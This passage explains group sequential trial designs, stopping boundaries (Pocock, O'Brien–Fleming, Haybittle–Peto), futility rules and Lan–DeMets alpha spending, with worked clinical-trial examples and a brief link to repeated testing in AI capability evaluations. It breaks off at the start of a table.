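# Group sequential designs and alpha spending in adaptive trials, and their use for AI evaluations that change mid-course

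## What repeated looks and mid-trial changes do to the false positive rate

Group sequential and adaptive designs let investigators analyse a clinical trial's data before the trial ends, and stop or alter the trial based on the results, while keeping the chance of a false positive below a stated limit. A conventional trial fixes its size in advance and tests its main question once. Many large trials cannot run that way because a committee reviews the results as they come in, and each time the committee could declare success, it has another opportunity to mistake chance for a treatment effect. Peter Armitage and other statisticians worked on this problem from the 1950s. Practical stopping boundaries, which set how strong the evidence must be at each analysis, followed in the 1970s. In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced alpha spending, which lets the timing of the analyses vary.

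### One trial and one test

The ACTG 076 trial, run in France and the United States, tested whether AZT prevents mothers from passing HIV to their infants by comparing the drug with a placebo. The investigators planned for 636 mother-and-infant pairs. The University of Washington's *Lecture 4*, a set of teaching slides on trial monitoring, reports that at an early analysis, among 363 infants whose HIV status was known, 13 in the AZT arm and 40 in the placebo arm had the virus.

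The null hypothesis here is that AZT makes no difference to transmission. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error, or false positive. Alpha is the highest probability of this error that the design allows, commonly 5%. Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when an effect of a stated size is real.

To decide whether to reject the null hypothesis, statisticians compare the observed difference with the differences that chance would produce. If the 363 births were split evenly between the two arms, the infection rates would be about 7% and 22%, a gap of 15 percentage points. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would vary from one such trial to the next, is about 3.7 points. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives the z statistic, which is about 4 here and 4.03 in the lecture's calculation from the actual data.

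When the null hypothesis is true and the sample is large, Z follows the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it lies above 1.96 in 2.5% of trials and below −1.96 in another 2.5%. A two-sided test at 5% rejects the null hypothesis in both cases, so it can detect harm as well as benefit. A one-sided test at 2.5% rejects only when Z exceeds 1.96. Both tests require the same Z to show that a treatment works, and papers on trials use them interchangeably. A Z of 4.03 or more would occur in about three of every 100,000 trials of a drug with no effect.

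The analysis of the 363 births was an interim analysis, or look, meaning that it took place before the trial's planned end. Trial statisticians measure a trial's progress by its information, defined as 1 divided by the variance of the estimated effect. For most estimates, information grows in proportion to the number of participants. In a survival trial, it grows with the number of deaths or other events the trial counts, regardless of how many people have enrolled. The information fraction, t, is the share of the planned total information collected by a given look. For ACTG 076, it was 363/636, or 0.57.

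Information also determines how early a real effect will show. If investigators expect Z to be θ at the end of the trial, they should expect it to be θ√t when a fraction t of the information has been collected. A one-sided test at 2.5% has 90% power when θ is 3.24 (the threshold of 1.96 plus 1.28). Halfway through, the expected Z is 2.29, and a real effect of the planned size would put Z above 1.96 in about 63% of trials. Waiting for the second half of the data would then mean giving more mothers a placebo when the evidence for the drug might already be good.

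For this reason, trials have data and safety monitoring boards. The lecture describes a typical board as three to nine outside experts who meet once or twice a year, review safety and efficacy while the study team stays blinded to the results, and advise the sponsor whether to continue. A board that meets twice a year during a five-year trial reviews the data ten times.

### Testing at 5% every time

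Suppose AZT had no effect, and the board tested the data halfway through and again at the end, declaring an effect whenever Z lay outside ±1.96. At the halfway look, 5% of such trials would give a false positive. The other 95% would continue, and some of them would give one at the end. The chance of a false positive somewhere in the trial is therefore more than 5%, even though each test alone has a 5% false positive rate.

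Calculating how far the false positive rate exceeds 5% is harder. Earlier theory had left basic questions open, such as the chance of reaching a significant result within the first 50 tests, or whether the inflation becomes noticeable only after a very large number of tests. In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe studied the problem for binomial, normal and exponential observations in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*, and obtained exact results for the binomial case by direct calculation.

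Even two looks raise the false positive rate of an uncorrected two-sided test at the 5% level to about 8%. Five looks raise it to about 14%, and ten to about 19%. The table gives a fuller set of these rates, from the University of Washington lecture, beside the rates that would hold if every look used entirely new data.

| Number of looks | Tests at 5%, equally spaced looks | Tests at 5%, independent looks | Tests at 1%, equally spaced looks |
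|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 9.8% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 14.3% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 12.6% | 18.5% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 22.6% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 40.1% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 64.2% | 6.4% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For one-sided tests at 2.5% the rates in the 5% columns roughly halve, so that two equally spaced looks give a little over 4%.

The figures for independent looks come from the formula 1 − 0.95^k. Each test has a 95% chance of avoiding a false positive, so k independent tests all avoid one with probability 0.95^k. The looks in a trial are correlated, because every later analysis includes all the data from the earlier ones. If Z₁ is the z statistic from the first half of the data and Z′ is the z statistic from the second half alone, the final statistic is (Z₁ + Z′)/√2. The correlation between Z₁ and the final statistic is therefore 1/√2, or about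 0.71. In general, the correlation between the z statistics at information fractions s and t, where s is the earlier, is √(s/t).

Correlation between looks keeps the total false positive rate down because the same trials tend to cross the threshold at both. With two looks, the separate error rates add up to 10%, but the total is 8.3%, so 1.7% of trials cross twice. If the looks were independent, only 0.25% would. This means that only about a third of the trials of a useless drug that look significant at the halfway point would still look significant at the end.

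Suppose the drug is useless and the first half of the data happens to give a Z₁ of 1.5. The final statistic will then exceed 1.96 if the second half gives a Z′ above 1.27, which has a 10% chance of happening. If Z₁ were zero, Z′ would have to exceed 2.77, and the chance of that is about 0.3%.

Each additional look raises the false positive rate by less than the one before. In a series of ten looks, the ninth and tenth z statistics are largely redundant, with a correlation of 0.95, so going from ten looks to twenty adds only five and a half percentage points to the rate. The spacing of the looks also matters. The lecture gives the extreme case of one look after 10 observations and another after 10,000. The first 10 observations are a negligible share of the data in the second test, so the two tests are nearly independent and the error rate comes to 9.75%.

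The false positive rate climbs toward 100% as looks are added, however slowly. The running sum of the data fluctuates, and given unlimited time it will exceed any fixed multiple of its standard error. An investigator who tests after every patient and can continue indefinitely is therefore certain to get a significant result eventually, even if the drug has no effect.

These figures apply to nearly all kinds of trial. In large samples, the z statistics from t-tests, comparisons of proportions and standard survival analyses have the same joint distribution over time, provided that the analyst measures the information fraction correctly. The figures assume that the investigators would claim success the first time the z statistic crossed the threshold. Meetings to check enrolment or data quality do not raise the false positive rate if the committee has no power to declare the treatment effective.

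The obvious fix is to use a stricter significance threshold for each test. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson, who co-wrote the 1969 paper, showed that a threshold of 1.07% at each of ten looks brings the overall rate back to 5%. That agrees with the table, where ten tests at 1% give 4.7%. McPherson also held that the trial protocol should state the number and timing of the looks in advance. The correction depends on this, because a threshold set for ten looks is too lenient for twenty.

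### Several endpoints and changes of plan

Investigators can raise a trial's false positive rate by looking repeatedly at one endpoint (an outcome that the trial measures and tests), by testing several endpoints, or by changing the trial in response to its data.

Testing several endpoints raises the false positive rate roughly as much as taking the same number of independent looks. In a hypothetical trial, a sponsor tests five unrelated endpoints at 5% each and will claim success if any is significant. The chance of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, is 22.6%. Endpoints measured on the same patients usually correlate, which lowers the rate somewhat. Combining multiple endpoints with repeated looks raises it further. If the sponsor tests each of the five endpoints at two equally spaced looks, each endpoint has an 8.3% chance of a false positive, and the family-wise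 error rate is about 35%.

Changes made after seeing the data are harder to count, because the extra tests may not appear in the report. An investigator who examines the same five endpoints and then names the best one as primary has in effect run five tests and published one. Changing the size of the trial has a similar but less visible effect. Suppose again that the drug is useless, and that Z is 1.0 halfway through. With the planned second half, the trial has a 3.8% chance of finishing above 1.96. If the investigators make the second part nearly three times as large as planned, the chance rises to 4.6%. An analysis that treats the final size as fixed from the start does not account for this increase.

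That gain is small, but investigators could get a similar one at almost every interim value by enlarging the trial when that helps and stopping when Z has already crossed the threshold. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), warns that changing the sample size based on the estimated effect can more than double the Type I error probability if the analysis ignores the change. Drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry agree on common technical guidelines through the ICH.

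### What counts as an adaptive design

The guideline defines an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications to one or more aspects of the trial" based on an interim analysis of data from the trial's participants. "Prospectively planned" means the protocol sets out the possible changes before the trial begins. A group sequential design, where the only possible change is stopping early, meets this definition, as does a trial that starts with two doses and drops one halfway.

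ICH wrote E20 mainly for confirmatory trials, which are meant to establish that a treatment works, though it considers the principles relevant to every phase of development. The guideline doesn't cover unplanned changes, and gives the example of a protocol amendment that a monitoring committee proposes after unexpected interim results. Statisticians may still be able to help in such a case, but E20 has no rules for it. The guideline also excludes changes based entirely on information from outside the trial, and routine monitoring of matters such as enrolment and data quality. It doesn't discuss specific statistical methods.

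E20 also appears to still be a draft. The ICH Assembly endorsed it for public consultation on 25 June 2025, and FDA, the US drug regulator, published it that September on a page labelled "Not for implementation" (*E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials*, 2025). The only final guideline the Assembly adopted at its June 2026 meeting was an annex on good clinical practice, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026). Eglovitch's *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (2026) does not include E20 among the efficacy guidelines on which ICH had reported progress. The Assembly met again that November and adopted a guideline on stability testing "among other things", according to GMP Publishing's news page *ICH*. As of 4 December 2026, no report had surfaced that E20 was also adopted there, so its status is worth checking with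 ICH before relying on it.

People who test AI models can make the same mistakes. An evaluation suite is a set of tasks, with scoring and running conditions, that measures what a model can do. A developer may use one to support the claim that a dangerous capability lies below some threshold. The evaluators may run the suite on successive versions of the model and score several capabilities each time. They may also add tasks or repair faulty ones after seeing results, and ICH's guideline does not cover unforeseen repairs. Can a developer who extends or corrects a suite during testing still state an accurate error rate for the conclusion, and how much of the procedure would the developer have to specify before the first run?

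## Choosing boundaries for stopping early

McPherson's threshold of 1.07% at each of ten looks is one of many ways to bring the overall false positive rate back to 5%. Investigators could instead set a very strict threshold early and one close to 5% at the end. Boundaries with the same overall false positive rate can differ widely in how soon they let a trial stop and how many participants it may need.

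### Calculating a boundary

Take a trial with one look halfway and one at the end, and suppose the investigators want the same threshold, c, at both. They need the value of c that gives a trial of a useless drug a 5% chance of crossing at least once:

P(|Z₁| ≥ c or |Z₂| ≥ c) = 0.05

The two z statistics have a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.71, so a computer can find this probability for any c. It is 8.3% when c is 1.96 and falls to 5% when c is 2.178, which makes each look a two-sided test at about 2.9%. A Bonferroni correction, which divides alpha among the tests, would set the threshold at 2.24. *GSD intro*, a chapter in the manual for the statistics program Stata, describes that correction as too conservative for interim analyses because it doesn't use the correlation.

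For five or ten looks, the calculation is easier with the B-value. *Interim Monitoring*, the University of Washington lecture, defines it as B(t) = √t × Z(t), so B and Z are equal at the end of the trial. The B-value behaves like a running sum. Its change from one look to the next depends only on the data that arrived in between, so that change is independent of all earlier data. If the drug has no effect, the change over a fifth of the trial has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.2.

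With five equally spaced looks, the computer starts from the distribution of B at the first look. The part of that distribution outside the boundary is the probability of stopping there. The computer discards this part, since those trials are over, and adds an independent normal change to the rest to get the distribution at the second look. It repeats these steps through the fifth look. The five stopping probabilities add up to the overall false positive rate. If the total is too high, the computer raises the boundary and starts again. The same procedure gives the trial's power if each change has a positive mean, as it would with a working drug.

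A boundary with five looks has five thresholds, but fixing the total type I error rate at 5% gives only one equation. The statistician therefore has to choose the boundary's shape, meaning the relative sizes of the thresholds, before the error rate can determine its height. The best-known boundaries differ in shape.

### Pocock, O'Brien–Fleming and Haybittle–Peto

Stuart Pocock's 1977 boundary uses the same z threshold at every look. The threshold is 2.178 for two looks, as calculated above, 2.413 for five, and 2.555 for ten. The ten-look threshold corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 1.06%, almost exactly McPherson's figure. When the test statistic is not normally distributed, as in a t-test on a small sample, Pocock recommended using the equivalent p-value as the threshold.

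In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that starts very high and falls with each look. Its z threshold at look i is proportional to 1/√i. With five looks, the threshold is 4.562/√i, which falls from 4.562 at the first look to 2.040 at the last. On the B scale this boundary is flat, so the trial stops at the first look where B reaches 2.040.

The Haybittle–Peto boundary is older, dating from a 1971 paper by John Haybittle, and needs almost no calculation. In the original version, the trial stops early only if Z reaches 3, and the final test uses the usual threshold of 1.96. This lets the overall false positive rate rise slightly above 5%, though with five looks it cannot exceed 6.1%, the sum of the rates for each look. A later version removes the excess by using a one-sided p-value threshold of 0.001 at each interim look and subtracting those amounts from the significance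 level of the final test. A trial with four interim looks therefore uses 0.025 − 0.004 = 0.021 at the end.

The table gives all three boundaries for five equally spaced looks and an overall two-sided error rate of 5%, with two-sided p-values in brackets. The Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming figures come from *Sequential monitoring of clinical trials*, a tutorial on the gsDesign software package. The Haybittle–Peto column uses the later version. The last column shows the z statistics of a hypothetical trial.

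| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto | Hypothetical trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 (0.0158) | 4.56 (<0.0001) | 3.09 (0.002) | 2.10 |
| 2 | 2.41 (0.0158) | 3.23 (0.0012) | 3.09 (0.002) | 2.50 |
| 3 | 2.41 (0.0158) | 2.63 (0.0084) | 3.09 (0.002) | 2.80 |
| 4 | 2.41 (0.0158) | 2.28 (0.0226) | 3.09 (0.002) | 3.15 |
| 5 | 2.41 (0.0158) | 2.04 (0.0414) | 2.03 (0.042) | not needed |

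An investigator who tested at the 5% level at every look would claim success at the first, because 2.10 exceeds 1.96. The trial stops at the second look with Pocock's boundary, the third with O'Brien–Fleming, and the fourth with Haybittle–Peto. All three boundaries lead to the same conclusion about the drug, but the trial collects twice as much data with Haybittle–Peto as with Pocock.

When the result is weaker, the choice of boundary can change the trial's conclusion as well as when it stops. Suppose a second hypothetical trial has z statistics of 0.9, 1.5, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.25. It crosses no boundary before the final analysis, where the p-value is 0.024. That is a success under O'Brien–Fleming or Haybittle–Peto and a failure under Pocock. Investigators who chose Pocock would then have to explain why a result that would be significant in a trial with a single analysis does not count. The Pocock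 boundary is stricter at the final analysis because it gave the trial a better chance of stopping at the earlier ones.

The boundaries can also be expressed as the estimated effect needed to stop. At the first of five looks, O'Brien–Fleming requires an effect 3.1 times as large as the one the investigators planned for, and Pocock requires one 1.5 times as large. At the third look both boundaries are near the planned effect (1.04 and 0.87 times), and at the last both are well below it (0.62 and 0.68 times). An O'Brien–Fleming trial therefore almost never stops at the first look. If the drug works exactly as planned, the chance is 0.1%, compared with 21% for Pocock.

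#### Why the O'Brien–Fleming boundary falls at that rate

Under Haybittle–Peto, a trial can miss the boundary at one look and then cross it after the results get worse, an awkward property that *Interim Monitoring* calls a "reversal of fortune". Suppose Z is 3.0 at the fourth of five looks and 2.5 at the end. The fourth result is below 3.09, so the trial continues, and the fifth is above 2.03, so the investigators declare success. But the B-value fell from 2.68 to 2.50, which means that patients in the last fifth of the trial did slightly worse on the drug than on the control.

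A boundary that is flat on the B scale prevents this. To cross it for the first time at the final look, B has to rise from below 2.04 to above it, so the last batch of data must favour the drug. Pocock's boundary, which rises on the B scale, also prevents the problem. According to the lecture, O'Brien–Fleming is the steepest falling boundary that prevents it.

The lecture also lists reasons to prefer Haybittle–Peto. It works for any timing of the looks and any test statistic, because the sum of the error rates at each look is an upper limit on the overall error rate, however the tests are correlated. A monitoring board can also apply it without software. The reversals described above need a z statistic between about 2.3 and 3.09 just before the end, which is uncommon, and a board would presumably notice one. The objection is valid but seems minor compared with the convenience, at least for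 a trial with few looks.

#### The Wang–Tsiatis family

In 1987, Samuel Wang and Anastasios Tsiatis joined Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming into one family with an adjustable shape. The threshold at look i of k is

zᵢ = C × (i/k)^(Δ − ½)

where Δ sets the shape and the computer chooses C so that the overall rate equals alpha. When Δ is ½ the exponent is zero and every threshold is the same, as in Pocock. When Δ is 0 the threshold is proportional to 1/√i, as in O'Brien–Fleming. A value of ¼ gives a compromise that, for five looks, starts near 3.2 and ends near 2.1. The first hypothetical trial would stop at its third look under that boundary. Stata notes that Δ can also lie outside this range, which gives boundaries stricter at the start than O'Brien–Fleming or more lenient than Pocock.

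### What the boundary costs in participants

A stricter final threshold makes a real effect harder to detect, so a trial with interim looks must plan for more participants than a single-analysis trial with the same power. For five looks and 90% power, *Sequential monitoring of clinical trials* puts the increase at about 21% for Pocock and just under 3% for O'Brien–Fleming. The 21% is the increase in maximum sample size, which a trial reaches only if it runs to its last look, although the tutorial calls it an increase in expected sample size.

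The expected sample size is the average number of participants over many repetitions of the trial, including those that stop early. It depends on whether the drug works. The next table gives both figures for a trial that would need 1,000 participants with a single analysis, calculated from the stopping probabilities in the tutorial.

| | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of participants | about 1,210 | about 1,030 |
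| Average if the drug works as planned | about 685 | about 750 |
| Average if the drug has no effect | about 1,180 | about 1,020 |
| Chance of stopping by the second look if the drug works as planned | 47% | 13% |

When the drug works, both designs save at least a quarter of the participants on average. Pocock saves about 65 more participants than O'Brien–Fleming, but the sponsor has to be ready to enrol about 180 more if the trial runs to the end. The difference between the maximums shrinks with fewer looks. For three looks, Stata's *gs*, the manual's chapter on the design commands, gives increases over a single-analysis trial of 15% for Pocock and 1.6% for O'Brien–Fleming. For Haybittle–Peto with five looks, the increase can't be more than about 5%, because a single-analysis trial enlarged by that much would already have 90% power at the final threshold of 2.03.

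Pocock's boundary suits a trial where stopping very early is highly valuable and the sponsor can afford the larger maximum sample size, but few trials meet both conditions. Most sponsors struggle to raise money for a fifth more participants than a simple trial would need, and most boards do not want to stop after the first fifth of the data anyway. Early in a trial, staff may still be misunderstanding the protocol, according to the lecture, and few patients will have been on the drug long enough to show side effects. Pocock himself advises against using his procedure. O'Brien–Fleming has become popular because it allows very early stopping only for overwhelming evidence and leaves the final test almost unchanged.

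In E20, ICH asks sponsors to justify their choice of boundary by how persuasive an early result needs to be, how likely early stopping is, and the expected and maximum sample sizes. The draft also limits how early a trial should stop, since a short trial provides less information about safety, secondary endpoints and subgroups. For preventive vaccines, or drugs that people with non-life-threatening conditions will take for years, regulators expect a minimum number of participants and length of follow-up, which may rule out an early look. Crossing a boundary is therefore not enough to justify stopping. In ACTG 076, the z statistic of 4.03 at 57% of the information would have comfortably crossed any of the three boundaries, but the board still had to consider whether the safety data were adequate.

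The savings also depend on how quickly results come in. If patients take a week to respond, a trial that stops with half its results in has enrolled about half its participants. If the outcome takes 18 months, the sponsor may have enrolled nearly everyone by that point, so stopping spares few people from joining. When a trial stops early, ICH recommends reporting both the interim analysis that crossed the boundary and a later one that includes the results still arriving when the decision was made.

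### Stopping for futility

With the boundaries described so far, 95% of trials of a useless drug run to the end. Many trials therefore also include a rule for futility stopping, which means ending the trial because it is unlikely to show the effect sought. Stopping a test early in favour of the null hypothesis is an older idea than group sequential trials. Stata traces it to Abraham Wald, who developed a sequential test in 1943 for the US military's weapons testing. Wald's test could stop with either conclusion but had no maximum sample size.

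Boards often judge futility by conditional power, the probability that the trial will finish with a significant result, given the data so far and an assumption about the true effect. The B-value makes this easy to calculate. If θ is the expected final Z under the assumed effect, the remaining data will add a normal amount with mean θ(1 − t) and variance 1 − t. For a final threshold c, conditional power is

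CP = 1 − Φ( [c − B(t) − θ(1 − t)] / √(1 − t) )

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Suppose a trial with 90% power at a one-sided 2.5% level has a Z of 0.5 halfway through. Its B-value is 0.35, so it needs to gain 1.61 in the second half to reach 1.96. If the planned effect is real, the expected gain is 1.62 and conditional power is 51%. If the true effect is whatever the first half showed, the expected gain is only 0.35 and conditional power is 4%. If the drug does nothing, conditional power is 1%.

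The same data can therefore suggest a fair chance of success or almost none, depending on θ. Using the planned effect favors the drug, because an interim Z of 0.5 is some evidence that the plan was too optimistic. Using the current trend treats a noisy early estimate as the truth. A board can calculate both to see how robust its decision is.

#### How many good drugs a futility rule stops

One possible rule stops this trial halfway if conditional power under the current trend is below 22%, which corresponds to Z below 1.0. If the drug is useless, the trial would stop early 84% of the time, which is a large saving. If the drug works as well as planned, the trial would still stop early about 10% of the time. Roughly half of those stopped trials would have succeeded had they continued, so the rule reduces power from 90% to about 85%.

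The sponsor can recover the lost power by making the trial larger, but the increase can be large. In one worked example in Stata's *gs*, a three-look O'Brien–Fleming design needs a maximum sample size 1.6% above that of a single-analysis trial. Adding a Pocock-shaped futility boundary, which permits stopping if Z lies within ±0.47 at the first look or ±1.34 at the second, raises the increase to 26%. Futility rules that rarely stop a trial early require a much smaller increase. Another example in the same chapter, a one-sided design with futility thresholds of −0.78 and 0.78, has a maximum only 3.1% above the single-analysis trial.

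#### Binding and nonbinding rules

Futility stopping reduces false positives as well as power. Some trials of useless drugs start badly, recover by luck and finish with Z above 1.96, and a futility rule stops many of them before they recover. In the halfway example, about 0.5 percentage points of the 2.5% false positive rate come from trials where Z was below 1.0 at the look. If the board always obeys the rule, the actual rate is 2.0%.

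Under a binding rule, trials with a Z below 1.0 at the interim analysis never finish, so the statistician can lower the final threshold from 1.96 to about 1.85 and still have a false positive rate of 2.5%. This recovers some power without adding participants. But the calculation is correct only if the board stops the trial every time the rule applies. If boards always overrode the rule and kept the lower threshold, the false positive rate would be 3.2%.

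With a nonbinding rule, the statistician sets the efficacy thresholds as if there were no futility rule. The board can then follow or ignore the futility boundary without raising the false positive rate above 2.5%. According to Stata, a nonbinding design needs a slightly larger sample than a binding design with the same power.

ICH recommends nonbinding rules because deciding on futility "is usually not an algorithmic process". A board might have sound reasons to continue despite a disappointing primary endpoint, such as a good safety record or encouraging results on another outcome. Under a binding rule, the trial would lose its error guarantee if it continued. The recommendation seems right for most trials, given how little a binding rule saves. A sponsor who adopts a binding rule also relies on a board that is supposed to be independent to commit to a decision before seeing the data.

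### Aducanumab

A nonbinding rule protects the false positive rate, but the forecast of futility can still be wrong. Two trials of aducanumab, an antibody Biogen tested against Alzheimer's disease, showed how such a forecast can fail.

Biogen began the trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, in 2015 with the same design. Each assigned about 1,650 people with early Alzheimer's to a high dose, a low dose or placebo, and measured their decline over 78 weeks on a clinical rating scale where higher scores are worse. A planned interim analysis met the criteria for futility, and Biogen announced on 21 March 2019 that it was ending both trials. According to the company's *NCT02477800 Synopsis*, no participant received another dose after the announcement.

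That October, Biogen reversed its position after analysing a larger data set, in which EMERGE had met its primary endpoint. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* reports that scores worsened by 1.74 points on placebo and 1.35 on the high dose, about 22% less decline with treatment. ENGAGE showed no benefit, and its high-dose group did slightly worse than the placebo group, according to the review *Is Aducanumab for LMICs?*.

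Biogen had specified the futility rule in advance and followed it, but the way the rule predicted the missing data was flawed. Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues, in *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer’s Disease*, identify two assumptions that turned out to be false: that the drug would have a similar effect in both trials, and that the effect would not change substantially over time.

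The assumption of similar effects mattered because the futility analysis pooled the two trials. Pooling makes an estimate more precise when the trials agree, but otherwise the weaker trial lowers the forecast for the stronger one. Suppose two trials of equal size are halfway through, with a Z of 1.5 in one and −1.0 in the other. If the board predicts the better trial's second half from that trial's own trend, its conditional power is 59%. If the board uses the average of the two trends instead, conditional power falls to 15%, and many futility rules would stop the trial.

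Biogen amended the protocol twice during the trials, which changed the dose and so could have changed the effect over time. *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer's disease* describes the changes: patients who had paused treatment because of a side effect visible on brain scans could resume and build up to their target dose, and carriers of a gene variant that increases Alzheimer's risk could go up to the full 10 mg/kg in the high-dose group. Patients who enrolled later therefore tended to receive more of the drug. The interim analysis relied on patients who had enrolled earlier, so if a higher dose works better, it would underestimate the effect in later patients. In EMERGE, 29% of patients reached full dosing, compared with 22% in ENGAGE.

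The dosing explanation is plausible, but it is weak evidence that aducanumab works. Many of the people who proposed it worked for Biogen, and they did so after seeing which trial had succeeded. The gap in full dosing was also only seven percentage points, which is small to explain why one trial showed a clear benefit and the other showed none. Chance could account for much of the split. If the drug did nothing, at least one of two high-dose groups would still show a significant benefit about 5% of the time. If it had a modest effect that each trial had a 50% chance of detecting, half of such pairs of trials would end with one success and one failure.

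The futility forecast for EMERGE was still wrong, since it predicted failure and the trial then met its endpoint. The board could have caught the problem by calculating conditional power for each trial separately, under both the planned effect and the current trend, and checking whether later patients were receiving the same treatment as earlier ones. Neither step would have raised the false positive rate if the futility rule was nonbinding. Little could be recovered after the decision to stop was announced. *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer's Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis* reports that 874 people completed EMERGE and 938 completed ENGAGE, a little over half of those who had joined.

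## Spending alpha when the timing of looks may change

The Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming thresholds assume a preset number of equally spaced looks. Few trials keep to such a timetable, because boards meet when their members are free, enrolment often runs late, and in a survival trial nobody knows in advance when half the deaths will have occurred. A board that planned five looks and wants a sixth has no threshold for it, because the first five use up the whole 5% alpha.

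### The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial

This problem came up in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which compared propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 people who had recently had a heart attack. The main outcome was death from any cause. According to *Data and Safety Monitoring in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial* (Friedman, DeMets and Hardy), the monitoring board chose the O'Brien–Fleming boundary and expected to review the data seven times, about every six months, from May 1979 until the trial's scheduled end in June 1982.

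At the second look, in October 1979, the z statistic was already above 1.96. The O'Brien–Fleming threshold for the second of seven looks is 3.86, so the trial continued. In April 1981 the z statistic was 2.34, just short of the threshold of 2.44. A Norwegian trial of timolol, a similar drug, had just reported a fall in deaths from 16.2% to 10.4%. The board still let the trial continue. Every participant was by then at least six months past the heart attack, and nobody had shown that starting a beta-blocker that late helped.

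In October 1981 Z reached 2.82, above the threshold of 2.23. Mortality was 9.8% on placebo and 7.2% on propranolol. The consent form included a promise to stop the study as soon as the drug proved beneficial, which some took as a contract with the patients. The argument for continuing was that doctors would prescribe propranolol indefinitely, but the trial had very little data beyond three years. The board recommended stopping in a closely divided vote, and the trial ended nine months early.

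Critics later pointed out that the trial had not met the assumptions behind its boundary, as DeMets and Lan (1994) recount in *Interim Analysis*. The board had met on a calendar schedule, so the number of deaths between looks varied. Simulations suggested that this did little harm with an O'Brien–Fleming boundary. A harder problem was that the boundary had no threshold for an extra meeting, such as one between the fifth and sixth looks, or one a month after the sixth to settle a remaining issue. The search for such a threshold led to alpha spending.

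### The spending function

Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials*, proposed that investigators fix the rate at which a trial uses up its alpha and calculate each threshold only when the look takes place. The alpha spending function, α\*(t), is the total false positive probability that the trial may use by information fraction t. It is 0 at the start, never decreases, and equals α when t is 1.

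At the first look, the threshold c₁ is the value that a trial of a useless drug exceeds with probability α\*(t₁). At look k, the threshold cₖ solves

P(Z(t₁) < c₁, …, Z(tₖ₋₁) < cₖ₋₁, Z(tₖ) ≥ cₖ) = α\*(tₖ) − α\*(tₖ₋₁)

The left side is the probability of crossing for the first time at look k, and the right side is the alpha released since the previous look. A computer solves the equation by the same step-by-step method as before. The increments add up to α however many looks there are. The equation for look k does not depend on later looks, so the board can decide on those as it goes along.

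#### Choosing the function

Lan and DeMets derived their first function by imagining a board that watches the B-value continuously and stops the trial when it reaches a height a. If the drug has no effect, a B-value that has touched a is equally likely to be above or below it at any later time t. The chance of touching a by time t is therefore twice the chance of being above it at t, or 2[1 − Φ(a/√t)]. This equals 0.025 at the end of the trial, when t = 1, if a is 2.241.

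Since O'Brien–Fleming is also flat on the B scale, the resulting thresholds are close to the originals. With five equally spaced looks, the last three are 2.68, 2.29 and 2.03, compared with 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04. The first threshold is close to 4.9, which Lan and DeMets considered very conservative. They suggested capping the thresholds at 3.5. In their example with a one-sided alpha of 0.05, this only raises the second threshold from 2.89 to 2.91 and doesn't change the later ones.

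The same derivation fails for Pocock's boundary. Under continuous monitoring from the start, Z will cross any constant threshold almost immediately, because the first instant contains an unlimited number of nearly independent looks. Proschan, Lan and Wittes (2006) show in *Statistical Monitoring of Clinical Trials* that the limiting function would spend all the alpha at the first look. Lan and DeMets instead chose a logarithmic curve that resembles Pocock's spending for a moderate number of looks.

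Two other families let the statistician adjust the shape of the spending function. The University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring* credits the power family to Kim and DeMets (1987), in *Design and Analysis of Group Sequential-Tests*, which also extended the method to allow different thresholds for benefit and harm. Hwang, Shih and DeCani published the other family in 1990. The table gives all four functions and how much alpha each spends by halfway through a trial with a one-sided alpha of 0.025.

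| Function | α\*(t) | Alpha spent at t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien–Fleming type | 2[1 − Φ(z/√t)], where z = 2.241 for α = 0.025 | 0.0015 |
| Pocock type | α ln[1 + (e − 1)t] | 0.0155 |
| Power | α t^ρ | 0.0125 for ρ = 1; 0.0031 for ρ = 3 |
| Hwang–Shih–DeCani | α(1 − e^(−γt))/(1 − e^(−γ)) | 0.0030 for γ = −4; 0.0156 for γ = 1 |

A larger ρ or a more negative γ saves more alpha for the end. The lecture describes γ = −4 as similar to O'Brien–Fleming, although it spends twice as much alpha by the halfway point and a far larger multiple before that. With γ = 1, the function is almost identical to the Pocock type.

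The choice of spending function affects the sample size much as the choice of boundary does in the original designs. In the lecture's example with four equally spaced looks, the O'Brien–Fleming type adds about 2% to the sample size and the Pocock type adds about 18%.

### Moving a look and adding another

Suppose a trial plans one look at half the information and a final analysis, with a one-sided alpha of 0.025. The O'Brien–Fleming-type spending function divides 2.241 by √0.5, which gives 3.170. A standard normal variable exceeds 3.170 with probability 0.00076, and doubling that gives 0.0015 to spend at the first look. The threshold at that look is therefore 2.963.

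The trial then has 0.0235 of alpha left for the final analysis, where the threshold is 1.969. A single test with that threshold would have a false positive rate of 0.0245. The extra 0.001 is the probability of crossing both thresholds, which was already counted at the halfway look.

Suppose the board has to meet early, when only 40% of the information is available, and then asks for another look at 70%. The statistician puts the actual fractions into the same spending function and solves for new thresholds.

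| Information fraction | O'Brien–Fleming type: alpha spent so far | Threshold | Pocock type: alpha spent so far | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
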